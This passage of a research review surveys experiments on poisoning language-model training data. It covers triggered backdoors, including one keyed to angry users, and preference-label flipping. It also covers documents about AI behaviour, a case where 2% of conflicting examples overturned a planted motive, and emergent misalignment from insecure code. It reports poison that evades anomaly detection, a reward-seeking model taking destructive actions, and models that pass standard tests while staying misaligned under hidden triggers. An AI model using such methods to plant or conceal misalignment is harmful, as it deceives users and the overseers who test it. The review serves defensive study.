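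Insecure code was easier to plant. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new concept that contradicts what it knows. If they are right, users' votes may change a model's dispositions more easily than they plant facts. However, the habit they tested was a single coding mistake, which is far narrower than a general indifference to security.

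The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The ordinary ratings were mostly about other subjects, so they did little to counteract the poisoned ones. This fits the explanation for the *Best-of-Venom* results, though the evidence again comes from multiple-choice questions.

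The invented-animal attack had a much smaller effect when the team trained with DPO instead of KTO. With DPO, the false description appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper nonetheless describes the effects of the two methods as comparable.

### When the trigger is a kind of user

A backdoor becomes more like a general disposition as its trigger becomes broader. In *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is violent intent combined with anger, so the model assists an angry person who asks for help with violence, even if the attacker has no part in the conversation.

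The team used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry remarks in different styles and on different topics. They clustered the remarks by similarity and took the one nearest the centre of each cluster. They attached these remarks to violent requests in the training data and swapped the labels. They tested with other angry remarks, so a model that had only memorised particular sentences would do badly.

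With 1% of the training data poisoned using 100 different angry remarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with angry remarks it had not seen in training. With 10% poisoned using 2,000 remarks, the figure was 86%. The results were almost the same when the anger concerned topics absent from the training data, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to anger in general.

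The poison was responsible for only some of these answers. A comparison model, trained on 1% poison with a single rare word as its trigger, had never learned to associate anger with compliance, yet it gave harmful answers to 48% of the same angry requests. The poisoned models also gave harmful answers to about a quarter of normal prompts, so they were not very safe to begin with. The difference between 48% and 72% is a better guide to what the angry remarks added.

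Dutta and colleagues repeated the attack with PPO, and it worked almost as well as with DPO. With 1% of the data poisoned, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave harmful answers to 57% of the test requests after PPO and 62% after DPO. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 5% of the data for PPO. But the two experiments used different models and measures, and a corrupted reward model has many harmful answers to reinforce if the model being trained already answers many harmful requests.

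### Protecting preference data

Developers cannot simply delete pairs with harmful prompts, because safety training needs them. Looking for unusual pairs can also miss poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues report in the 2025 published version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that their poison evaded existing anomaly detection methods.

Dutta and colleagues tested six defences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the data poisoned. With five defences, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on unfamiliar angry remarks, compared with 76% without any defence. The most effective defence, which merges the poisoned model's parameters with those of other models, lowered the rate to 53%. The team also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It did better the more they told it about the trigger, but a real developer would seldom have that information.

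Changing who supplies the data may be more practical. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. An attacker working alone could then add a trigger or swap a label, but could not reliably do both to the same pair. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend using different sources for the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data. In their tests, a clean reward model seldom selected the planted opinion from the poisoned assistant's answers until most of them contained it. Experiments by Sanderson and colleagues also support separating the sources when the developer uses PPO. Separation protects DPO less, because poison in the preference data alone was enough for the attack to work.

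Shi and colleagues used their safety scores to clean data as well as to poison it. They deleted the pairs with the lowest scores, in which the chosen answer looked least safe compared with the rejected one. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the smaller reward model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% and the larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing more did not help. These gains came from removing ordinary errors in public datasets, so they do not show that the method would find pairs an attacker had planted. An attacker who knew how the scores worked could also try to choose pairs that scored high enough to be kept.

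Another approach is to change the training method so that a few wrong labels do less damage. Fu and colleagues found that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels was almost as vulnerable as standard DPO. Such methods usually treat errors as random, whereas an attacker concentrates errors on a trigger. Another variant, IPO, which limits how closely the model fits the training pairs, reduced the average damage from 30 points to 23.

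More recent work treats the errors as deliberate. Using a simplified mathematical model of the assistant, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses how an attacker could steer DPO towards a chosen behaviour by flipping a small set of labels. In response, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that are meant to withstand a limited number of flips, wherever the attacker places them. Such a guarantee covers only label changes, so it would not necessarily stop an attacker who adds new answers, as in *Best-of-Venom*, or who also poisons the fine-tuning data.

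## Documents about how AI systems behave, and the fine-tuning that overrides them

Preference data directly shapes how an assistant behaves, but text that merely describes AI behavior may shape it too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how every kind of character in its data behaves, including AI assistants, and people have written a great deal about machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. A model that later learns it is an AI assistant may behave like the machines in those texts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment as the first controlled study of this effect.

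Self-fulfilling misalignment can happen without an attacker, because novelists, journalists and safety researchers already publish text about AI systems that behave badly. An attacker could also publish such text to cause it deliberately. Developers can try the opposite by adding documents about AI systems that behave well to the training data. Researchers call this alignment pretraining, or alignment midtraining if developers add the documents only after pretraining.

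### Good and bad examples in pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received only this data. For another, the team removed most text about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more received all the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

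To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios based on texts about AI safety. Each scenario offers an AI two actions, and the model picks one by letter. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The misaligned action always brings an advantage that would serve many aims, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. These versions include both orders of the options because small models often favour whichever comes first. Random choices would score 50% on average.

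The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether what the models learned carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The team also tried adding the documents later, either during midtraining only or in a short final stage in which half the text was synthetic. The models trained this way received about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the models given the documents throughout training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training, which was the same for all the models.

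| Documents about AI | Covered scenarios, before | Uncovered scenarios, before | Covered scenarios, after | Uncovered scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad examples in the final stage | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
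| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Good examples in the final stage | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

Before post-training, bad examples spread throughout the data had little effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in scenarios the examples covered, and the rate stayed at 40% in scenarios they didn't cover. Both 45% and 51% are close to what random choice would produce. Good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over fully to the uncovered scenarios.

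Tice and colleagues conclude that bad documents do modest harm compared with the benefit of good ones. That is true of documents spread throughout training, but bad documents in the final stage raised misaligned choices by 29 percentage points on scenarios they covered and 28 points on scenarios they didn't. Timing mattered more than quantity, as it did when Souly and colleagues changed the order of their fine-tuning data.

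Some of the asymmetry may arise because the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more teaches a model little. The documents about well-behaved AI also often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, which may help a model recognise such situations. Removing text about AI provides no such examples, and it helped less than adding them did. The benefit of removal is hard to interpret because the filter took out neutral writing about AI as well as the alarming stories.

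### What survived post-training

The post-training consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, the model trained on bad examples throughout made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress.

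Chance is another possible explanation. Pretraining is expensive, so the team trained each model only once, and their error bars show variation between prompts, not between training runs. The same model had also behaved oddly earlier, in midtraining, when its misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps even though the proportion of bad documents hadn't changed. The team found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain this.

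Bad examples added late did leave lasting harm. The two models that received them chose the misaligned action 45% and 46% of the time after post-training, about ten points more than the ordinary model. The gap was about six points when the prompt began by telling the models that they were AI assistants. On the same test, Meta's Llama 2 assistant with 7 billion parameters chose the misaligned action 44% of the time and Olmo 3 did so 15% of the time, though neither had received any of these documents. The damage was therefore no larger than the ordinary differences between different developers' models.

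The post-training was also poorly suited to removing this kind of behaviour. Its safety examples were mostly about users asking for dangerous or offensive material, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. This mismatch may also be why post-training made the well-behaved models worse. The model that had received good examples in the final stage went from making misaligned choices 1% of the time to 15%.

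### How far the lesson spread

Models can easily tell which action in these scenarios is the misaligned one. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures which character a model takes the assistant to be, rather than what the model would do with real tools over a long task. Models of the size studied could not have managed such a task.

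Other tests suggest that the documents had a narrow effect. The models hardly differed on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They differed more in darker traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model broadly harmful.

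The team also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than documents written to match the scenarios. That weakens the case that ordinary science fiction makes models dangerous, since real novels are more like the rewritten ones than like short articles about an AI refusing to sabotage its successor. However, the team tested only stories about good AI, and only in midtraining.

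The number of synthetic documents was very large by the standards of data poisoning. They averaged about 740 tokens, so even the late versions used some 680,000 documents, compared with the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Fewer might have been enough, because the scores usually settled early in midtraining. An outsider could easily afford to generate the documents, since the team paid about $500 per billion tokens. Getting them into the last stages of training would be much harder, because developers select that data themselves.

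### A stronger model with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

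On the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller and all three behaved much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. The good and bad documents usually led to similar scores in seven chat evaluations, which included real conversations likely to provoke deception and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The good documents led to better scores on blackmail, while the bad ones led to better scores on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

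According to the post, the harm from bad documents tends to disappear after reasoning training. But the three versions' multiple-choice results still differed after that training, so distance from the documents seems to have mattered at least as much as the training itself.

More strangely, in every chat evaluation, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than the model trained without any. If a model simply imitated the AI characters it had read about, the bad documents should have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more easily in later training. The researchers say such text might also help a model notice when it is being tested, in which case the better scores would not mean better behaviour in use.

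These results are discouraging for an attacker, since training on 340 million tokens about treacherous AI did not make the model treacherous in general. But the researchers tested one model and one set of documents, and they say that using more text or introducing it earlier in training might have worked better.

### Values from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) argues that additions late in training are too shallow to give a model values. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted comments into about 10% of the documents, including every document that a classifier had marked as harmful and an equal quantity of harmless text. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, guided by a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added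 about 0.55% to the training data.

One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in the final stage. After identical fine-tuning, the first followed the constitution more closely and chose the risky action less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in its choices, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the models with late comments or none. The late comments produced no improvement in the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model, trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger one.

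This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which late documents had the strongest immediate effect, but the two teams taught different things. Tice and colleagues described AI systems in situations close to the test questions, and a model can learn that kind of answer pattern quickly. Minder and colleagues attached a consistent point of view to text on every subject, which may take longer to learn and generalize more widely once learned. Minder and colleagues also found that late comments were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. This fits the interpretation, because resisting jailbreaks is a narrower habit than a set of moral priorities.

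The benefits also shrank when the later fine-tuning examples did not match the character from pretraining. Minder and colleagues say that post-training has to bind the assistant to that character. Someone who has poisoned only web text could not arrange this the way a developer can. The comments also came after a special marker that the assistant would use later, which an outsider would not know. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that pretraining can instil values than that an attacker could instil them. The team did not try to plant harmful values.

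### The 2% conflict experiment

Developers hope that documents about how AI systems behave will settle a model's motives where fine-tuning examples leave them unclear. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well a motive taught this way withstands a few examples that contradict it. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews, so that a model would know little about the task beforehand.

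One set of documents described clerks who apply a charter exactly. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, holds any speciality the voyage needs and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. None of the rules involves cost. Another set described clerks who always choose the crew with the lowest total price. Both sets consisted of realistic documents such as memos, audit reports and blog posts.

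The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. Each version was trained on 190 million tokens from one set (about 47,000 documents, each used four times), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. A control version was trained on ordinary text alone. After general instruction training, all versions were trained on 8,192 examples of the clerk's task. In these examples, the crew selected under the charter was always the cheapest, so the right answer was consistent with both motives. The test used new cases in which the crew selected under the charter was not the cheapest.

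In a second round of fine-tuning, the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the two motives conflicted and the answer followed only one of them. The table shows the results for the GLM versions. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Chose the charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | All fit both motives | 37% | 55% |
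| Ordinary text | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Ordinary text | 2% favour the charter | 77% | 9% |
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% | 7% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 38% | 46% |

When every fine-tuning example fitted both motives, the documents determined how the models behaved. Adding 2% of conflicting examples cut the charter model's rule-following from 90% to 13%, close to the control's 5%, so the documents then made almost no difference. Increasing the documents about the charter from 190 million tokens to a billion raised the figure only to 17%.

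In the mirror case, profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues write that small doses reversed the preference in both directions, but this model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's. After the same fine-tuning, it followed the charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the control, so its documents still had a large effect. This resistance was an exception. Profit-seeking in a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters fell from 84% to 17%, about the same as in its control.

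The team trained only one model for most combinations, so the exact percentages could change in another run. The collapse of rule-following is more certain than any single figure, because it also occurred in both Gemma models that had learned the charter motive, which have 12 and 27 billion parameters. The documents had no effect at any dose on the smallest model, which has 4 billion.

### Why 2% was enough

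The other 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer either motive, because a clerk who follows the charter and a clerk who minimises cost would have answered them identically. Only the 164 conflicting examples distinguished the two motives, and all of them were poisoned to favour the same one.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such evidence can accumulate. Suppose a learner is choosing between two explanations of the data. Each example multiplies the odds between them by a factor k, which measures how much better one explanation predicts that example than the other does. After n examples:

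new odds = old odds × k^n

Examples that fit both motives equally have k = 1, so no number of them changes the odds. If each conflicting example favours profit by only 10%, so that k = 1.1, then 164 of them multiply the odds by about 6 million, which would outweigh even a strong initial belief in the charter.

Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and one of the team's other results does not fit it. The team trained models on a mixture in which 80% of the examples fitted both motives, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Most of the documents' influence disappeared, whereas by this calculation the conflicting examples should have cancelled out and left the documents to determine the motive.

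The models may instead have learned to weigh the two motives against each other. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the charter models kept choosing the charter's crew even when it cost much more than the cheapest one. When the motives conflicted in 2% of the fine-tuning examples, the models chose the charter's crew less often as the price difference grew. A model that had switched from one fixed rule to another would not have become sensitive to the size of that difference.

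The result matters for data poisoning because the change needed no trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip at least a quarter of their preference labels to produce a shift without one. Here, 164 examples were enough because the clean data did not compete with them, as in *Best-of-Venom*. A developer's data is likely to contain many such gaps, since a helpful answer to an ordinary question could come from a wish to help the user, please the company or score well. Developers can reduce the risk by including examples where the intended motive and its likely rivals lead to different answers.

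Unlike a realistic attack, the experiment used conflicting examples that demonstrated the same task as the test, in the same style. It therefore shows how a model came to favour profit when assigning crews, but not that it became greedier elsewhere.

### The model still endorsed the charter

The charter model's opinions hardly changed when its behaviour did. Baines and colleagues compared the version that followed the charter 90% of the time with the version that followed it 13% of the time. The two did about equally well in a quiz on the charter's clauses and recited its criteria equally often when asked how they would choose a crew. They applied its rules at similar rates to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. They were about equally likely to favour following a rule over making money when asked about other situations.

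Someone who interviewed both models would probably have judged them equally principled. This does not mean the second model was lying. It had learned about the charter from millions of tokens of documents, and the fine-tuning examples trained it to assign crews but not to explain its decisions, so they would not have changed what it said about rules.

Anthropic researchers saw something similar in a version of Claude Opus they had trained to seek reward. According to Baines and colleagues, the model took destructive actions to get reward but was indistinguishable from an ordinary version in chat-based tests.

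### Reinforcement learning

Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, so the team repeated the experiment with it. They used Gemma 4, a newer Google model with 26 billion parameters, and rewarded correct assignments when both motives led to the same answer. To keep the model's existing reasoning ability, they trained an unfinished version on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to Google's finished assistant.

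With ordinary fine-tuning, the charter documents clearly increased rule-following. The paper reports a 34% gain in its text, but its full results show 40% for the charter model and 20% for the control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8%, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. None of the rewarded cases had favoured profit over the charter, so this preference did not come from conflicting data. The model probably favoured cheap crews from the start, and reinforcement learning strengthens existing tendencies that earn a reward.

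When the model could reason before answering, the documents helped moderately before reinforcement learning and slightly less afterwards. The model often quoted the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and used it to narrow the choice, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The team could not tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them without following them.

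These results agree with OpenAI's finding that the influence of documents can fade in training for reasoning, but Baines and colleagues cite a case where it lasted. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. That work used high-quality examples explaining why a response was right, and the researchers who ran the stress test acknowledge that leading developers probably have better methods than the public ones copied for the test.

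### Some protection against opposing examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reported a more hopeful result. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed a model spec (a developer's statement of how a model should behave) and the reasons for it, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could take on different values, depending on how the documents had explained that behaviour. Anthropic reports that 41 million tokens of documents made fine-tuning more effective at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The researchers measured this by how often an agent misbehaved in simulated situations unlike its training.

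Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce both findings. For the first, they used fine-tuning examples that expressed a liking for cream cheese, and documents that linked this liking to either affordability or America. They tested whether the documents and fine-tuning together changed a model's wider values more than the two did separately. Across twelve tests on six models, the combination had a clear extra effect in six tests, a marginal one in one and none in five. The documents about America often made models favour America even without the cream cheese fine-tuning. So documents can change what a model learns from later examples, but they don't do so reliably.

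The second reproduction tested how well models resist bad examples. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned models on about 10,000 answers that followed the spec, and Baines and colleagues replaced some of these with answers that violated it. The table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then misbehaved as an agent.

| Share of answers violating the spec | With documents about the spec | Without documents |
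|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents protected the model somewhat, and it misbehaved about half as often as the other version with the same poison. But roughly 200 bad answers still made its misbehaviour five times as common. When 20% of the answers violated the spec, the rate reached 67%, the same as for the original assistant before any training. A newer Qwen3 model was less sensitive and returned to its original level only when 80% of the answers violated the spec. Li and colleagues had reported greater resistance, but Baines and colleagues point out that the misbehaviour rate in that earlier work started unusually high. This left it less room to rise, and the starting rate did not match other results in the same paper.

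This experiment is more worrying than the one with the trading crews, where the clean examples contained nothing about the model's motives. In this one, 98% of the answers demonstrated the intended values, yet the other 2% still had a large effect on situations that the fine-tuning never covered. A lack of competing evidence therefore cannot fully explain why small doses have large effects. One possibility is that openly bad answers are much stronger evidence of how an agent should act under pressure than good answers to ordinary questions. Each figure comes from only one training run, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

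### When later training has nothing to do with the value

A planted value may also fade even when no later training opposes it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals as the value to plant because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents presented concern for welfare as a normal part of competent work and stated that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other beings, but they never instructed the model to care about animals.

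The researchers then asked 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning, and another model judged the answers. The model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and compassionate answers. The document-trained model also showed more compassion for humans, whom the documents had not covered. But the comparison favours that model, because its training data contained 5.12 million tokens and the other model's only 0.19 million.

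The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals. The paper nonetheless lists among its contributions an increase in compassion that survives conventional fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's abstract supports the more cautious conclusion that values taught through documents may need to be deliberately preserved. Real post-training uses hundreds of times more examples, which suggests that values taught through a poisoner's documents would also be hard to preserve.

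Baines and colleagues found another case of erosion, using an invented programming language called Python 4. Their documents taught eight unusual rules, and fine-tuning then demonstrated four of them. The models began using those four rules more often and the other four less often. In the GLM model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50% after 1,024 examples, and in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 48% to 9%. The documents had also been more effective when they included worked examples. In the trading experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 65% of the time after training on documents with worked examples, 37% after documents that only described the rules, and 22% after ordinary text.

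Tice and colleagues, in contrast, found that later training changed little. They trained their finished assistants on a further 1.86 million conversations about coding and multiple-choice questions. Misaligned choices stayed near their post-training level, both in the models with good documents and in those with bad ones. These models had read far more documents than the animal study's model. They had also already been through more than two million post-training conversations, which had probably erased whatever was easy to erase.

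## How much harmful data makes a model broadly misaligned?

The bad answers in the model spec experiment openly broke the rules that the model was learning. But a model can also become broadly harmful after training on examples that contain nothing about rules or values, such as code with hidden flaws. This effect, called emergent misalignment, needs no trigger, so it comes closer to changing a model's character than most of the attacks described so far.

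### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A team led by Jan Betley first reported the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions and praised Nazi ideology.

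To measure this, the team asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for harmfulness and coherence, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly changed. The team had selected the eight questions, and the rate depends heavily on that choice. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

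Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Finally, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from the loss of refusals that Souly and colleagues induced.

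Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. Someone who adds flaws to a stranger's code without saying so probably means harm, and such a person would also give bad advice about other things.

Training data other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. The team got a similar result with number sequences that a model wrote under instructions to be evil, which often contained numbers such as 666. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, which is useful to an attacker because subtle errors are harder to spot.

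### Mixing good and bad examples

In these experiments every fine-tuning example was bad, but a data poisoner normally controls only a small part of a dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total. They tested the models with 44 questions and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned, a stricter definition than the original study's. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples (1,500) contained subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% (4,500) contained insecure code.

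*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports higher thresholds from another experiment with GPT-4o and training sets of 6,000 examples. Wrong advice on health, finance and law caused noticeable misalignment only when at least about 75% of the answers were wrong, and no mixture of good and bad code caused any. The paper is unreliable on smaller proportions of wrong data, because it describes the effect of 10–25% as insignificant in one place and as a dramatic loss of safety in another.

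These doses are far larger than those in the backdoor experiments, but similar to the 25% of labels that Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip to make a model more harmful without a trigger. Because the total number of examples stayed fixed, we can't tell from these results whether 1,500 bad answers would still have an effect among a million good ones. Wang and colleagues also caution that 25% is not a lower limit, since other poisoning attacks have worked with much less.

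### The persona feature

To find out what the bad examples had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Shi and colleagues used to choose which preference pairs to flip. This one had 2.1 million features, each of which tends to become active on texts that have something in common. Wang's team trained it on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining.

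The researchers ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each feature in the original model, a technique called steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned. Ten features had a strong effect. Weakening them in the misaligned models made their answers less misaligned.

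The most powerful of the ten features, which the team named "toxic persona", is active on pretraining text that quotes morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Across all the models the team examined, the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Most of the other features relate to sarcasm or fiction.

A narrow lesson may spread because the characters a model has learned to predict include villains as well as careful doctors. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more probable, including the model's tendency to answer as a villain would. A villain would answer other questions differently too, so the model's other answers also change. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers. Betley and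 colleagues also found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect does not depend on safety training.

The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples (300) were bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. A model's character may therefore begin to shift with much less bad data than the thresholds of 25% and 75% imply. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions either, but it was more deceptive in other tests, so a rise in the feature can indicate problems that the questions don't detect.

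The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least as measured by the questions. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on good examples, four per step. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned with secure code as the training data, and 0.5% with good health advice. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The team suggests that good data from another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading and does less to undo the original training.

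### Models that look aligned on standard tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether dilution and repair remove the bad persona or only limit where it appears. They trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions both in the standard way and with an added instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompt look a little like the insecure-code data. It is harmless in itself, and GPT-4o without the bad fine-tuning gives no misaligned answers when it is added.

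| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned, standard test | Misaligned, with code-style instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard test, even the models trained on 90% insecure code looked almost normal. With the code-style instruction, 20% insecure code harmed GPT-4o nearly as much as 90% did. Some misalignment appeared even at 5%, the level at which Wang and colleagues had seen the persona feature become more active without any visible change in behaviour.

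The standard test probably failed to detect so much insecure code because of the kind of clean data mixed with it. Wang and colleagues diluted the insecure code with secure code, which looks the same apart from the flaws, while Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with conversations. A model can easily distinguish code from conversation, so it can learn to behave badly when writing code and well in conversation.

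A difference in subject can have the same effect as a difference in format. The team trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were all poisonous and the rest were not. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the team rewrote the questions with a maritime theme, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% for a question about making quick money. Fish had become a trigger for misaligned answers in general because it distinguished the poisonous recipes from the rest, although nobody had designed it as one.

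Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in with the harmful data. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. On the standard test, about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the code-style instruction, 0.41% were misaligned, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, all on two of the eight questions. The later training had therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment. The remainder matters mostly as evidence that a model can do well on the standard test and still be misaligned.

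The averages also hide odd results on some individual questions. When asked to name one wish that somebody would grant no matter what, GPT-4o models trained on some high shares of insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers than those trained on lower shares. To check this, the team trained six models at each of three shares, and the difference was too large to be noise. Adding clean data can therefore sometimes increase misaligned answers, though it would be expected to reduce them.

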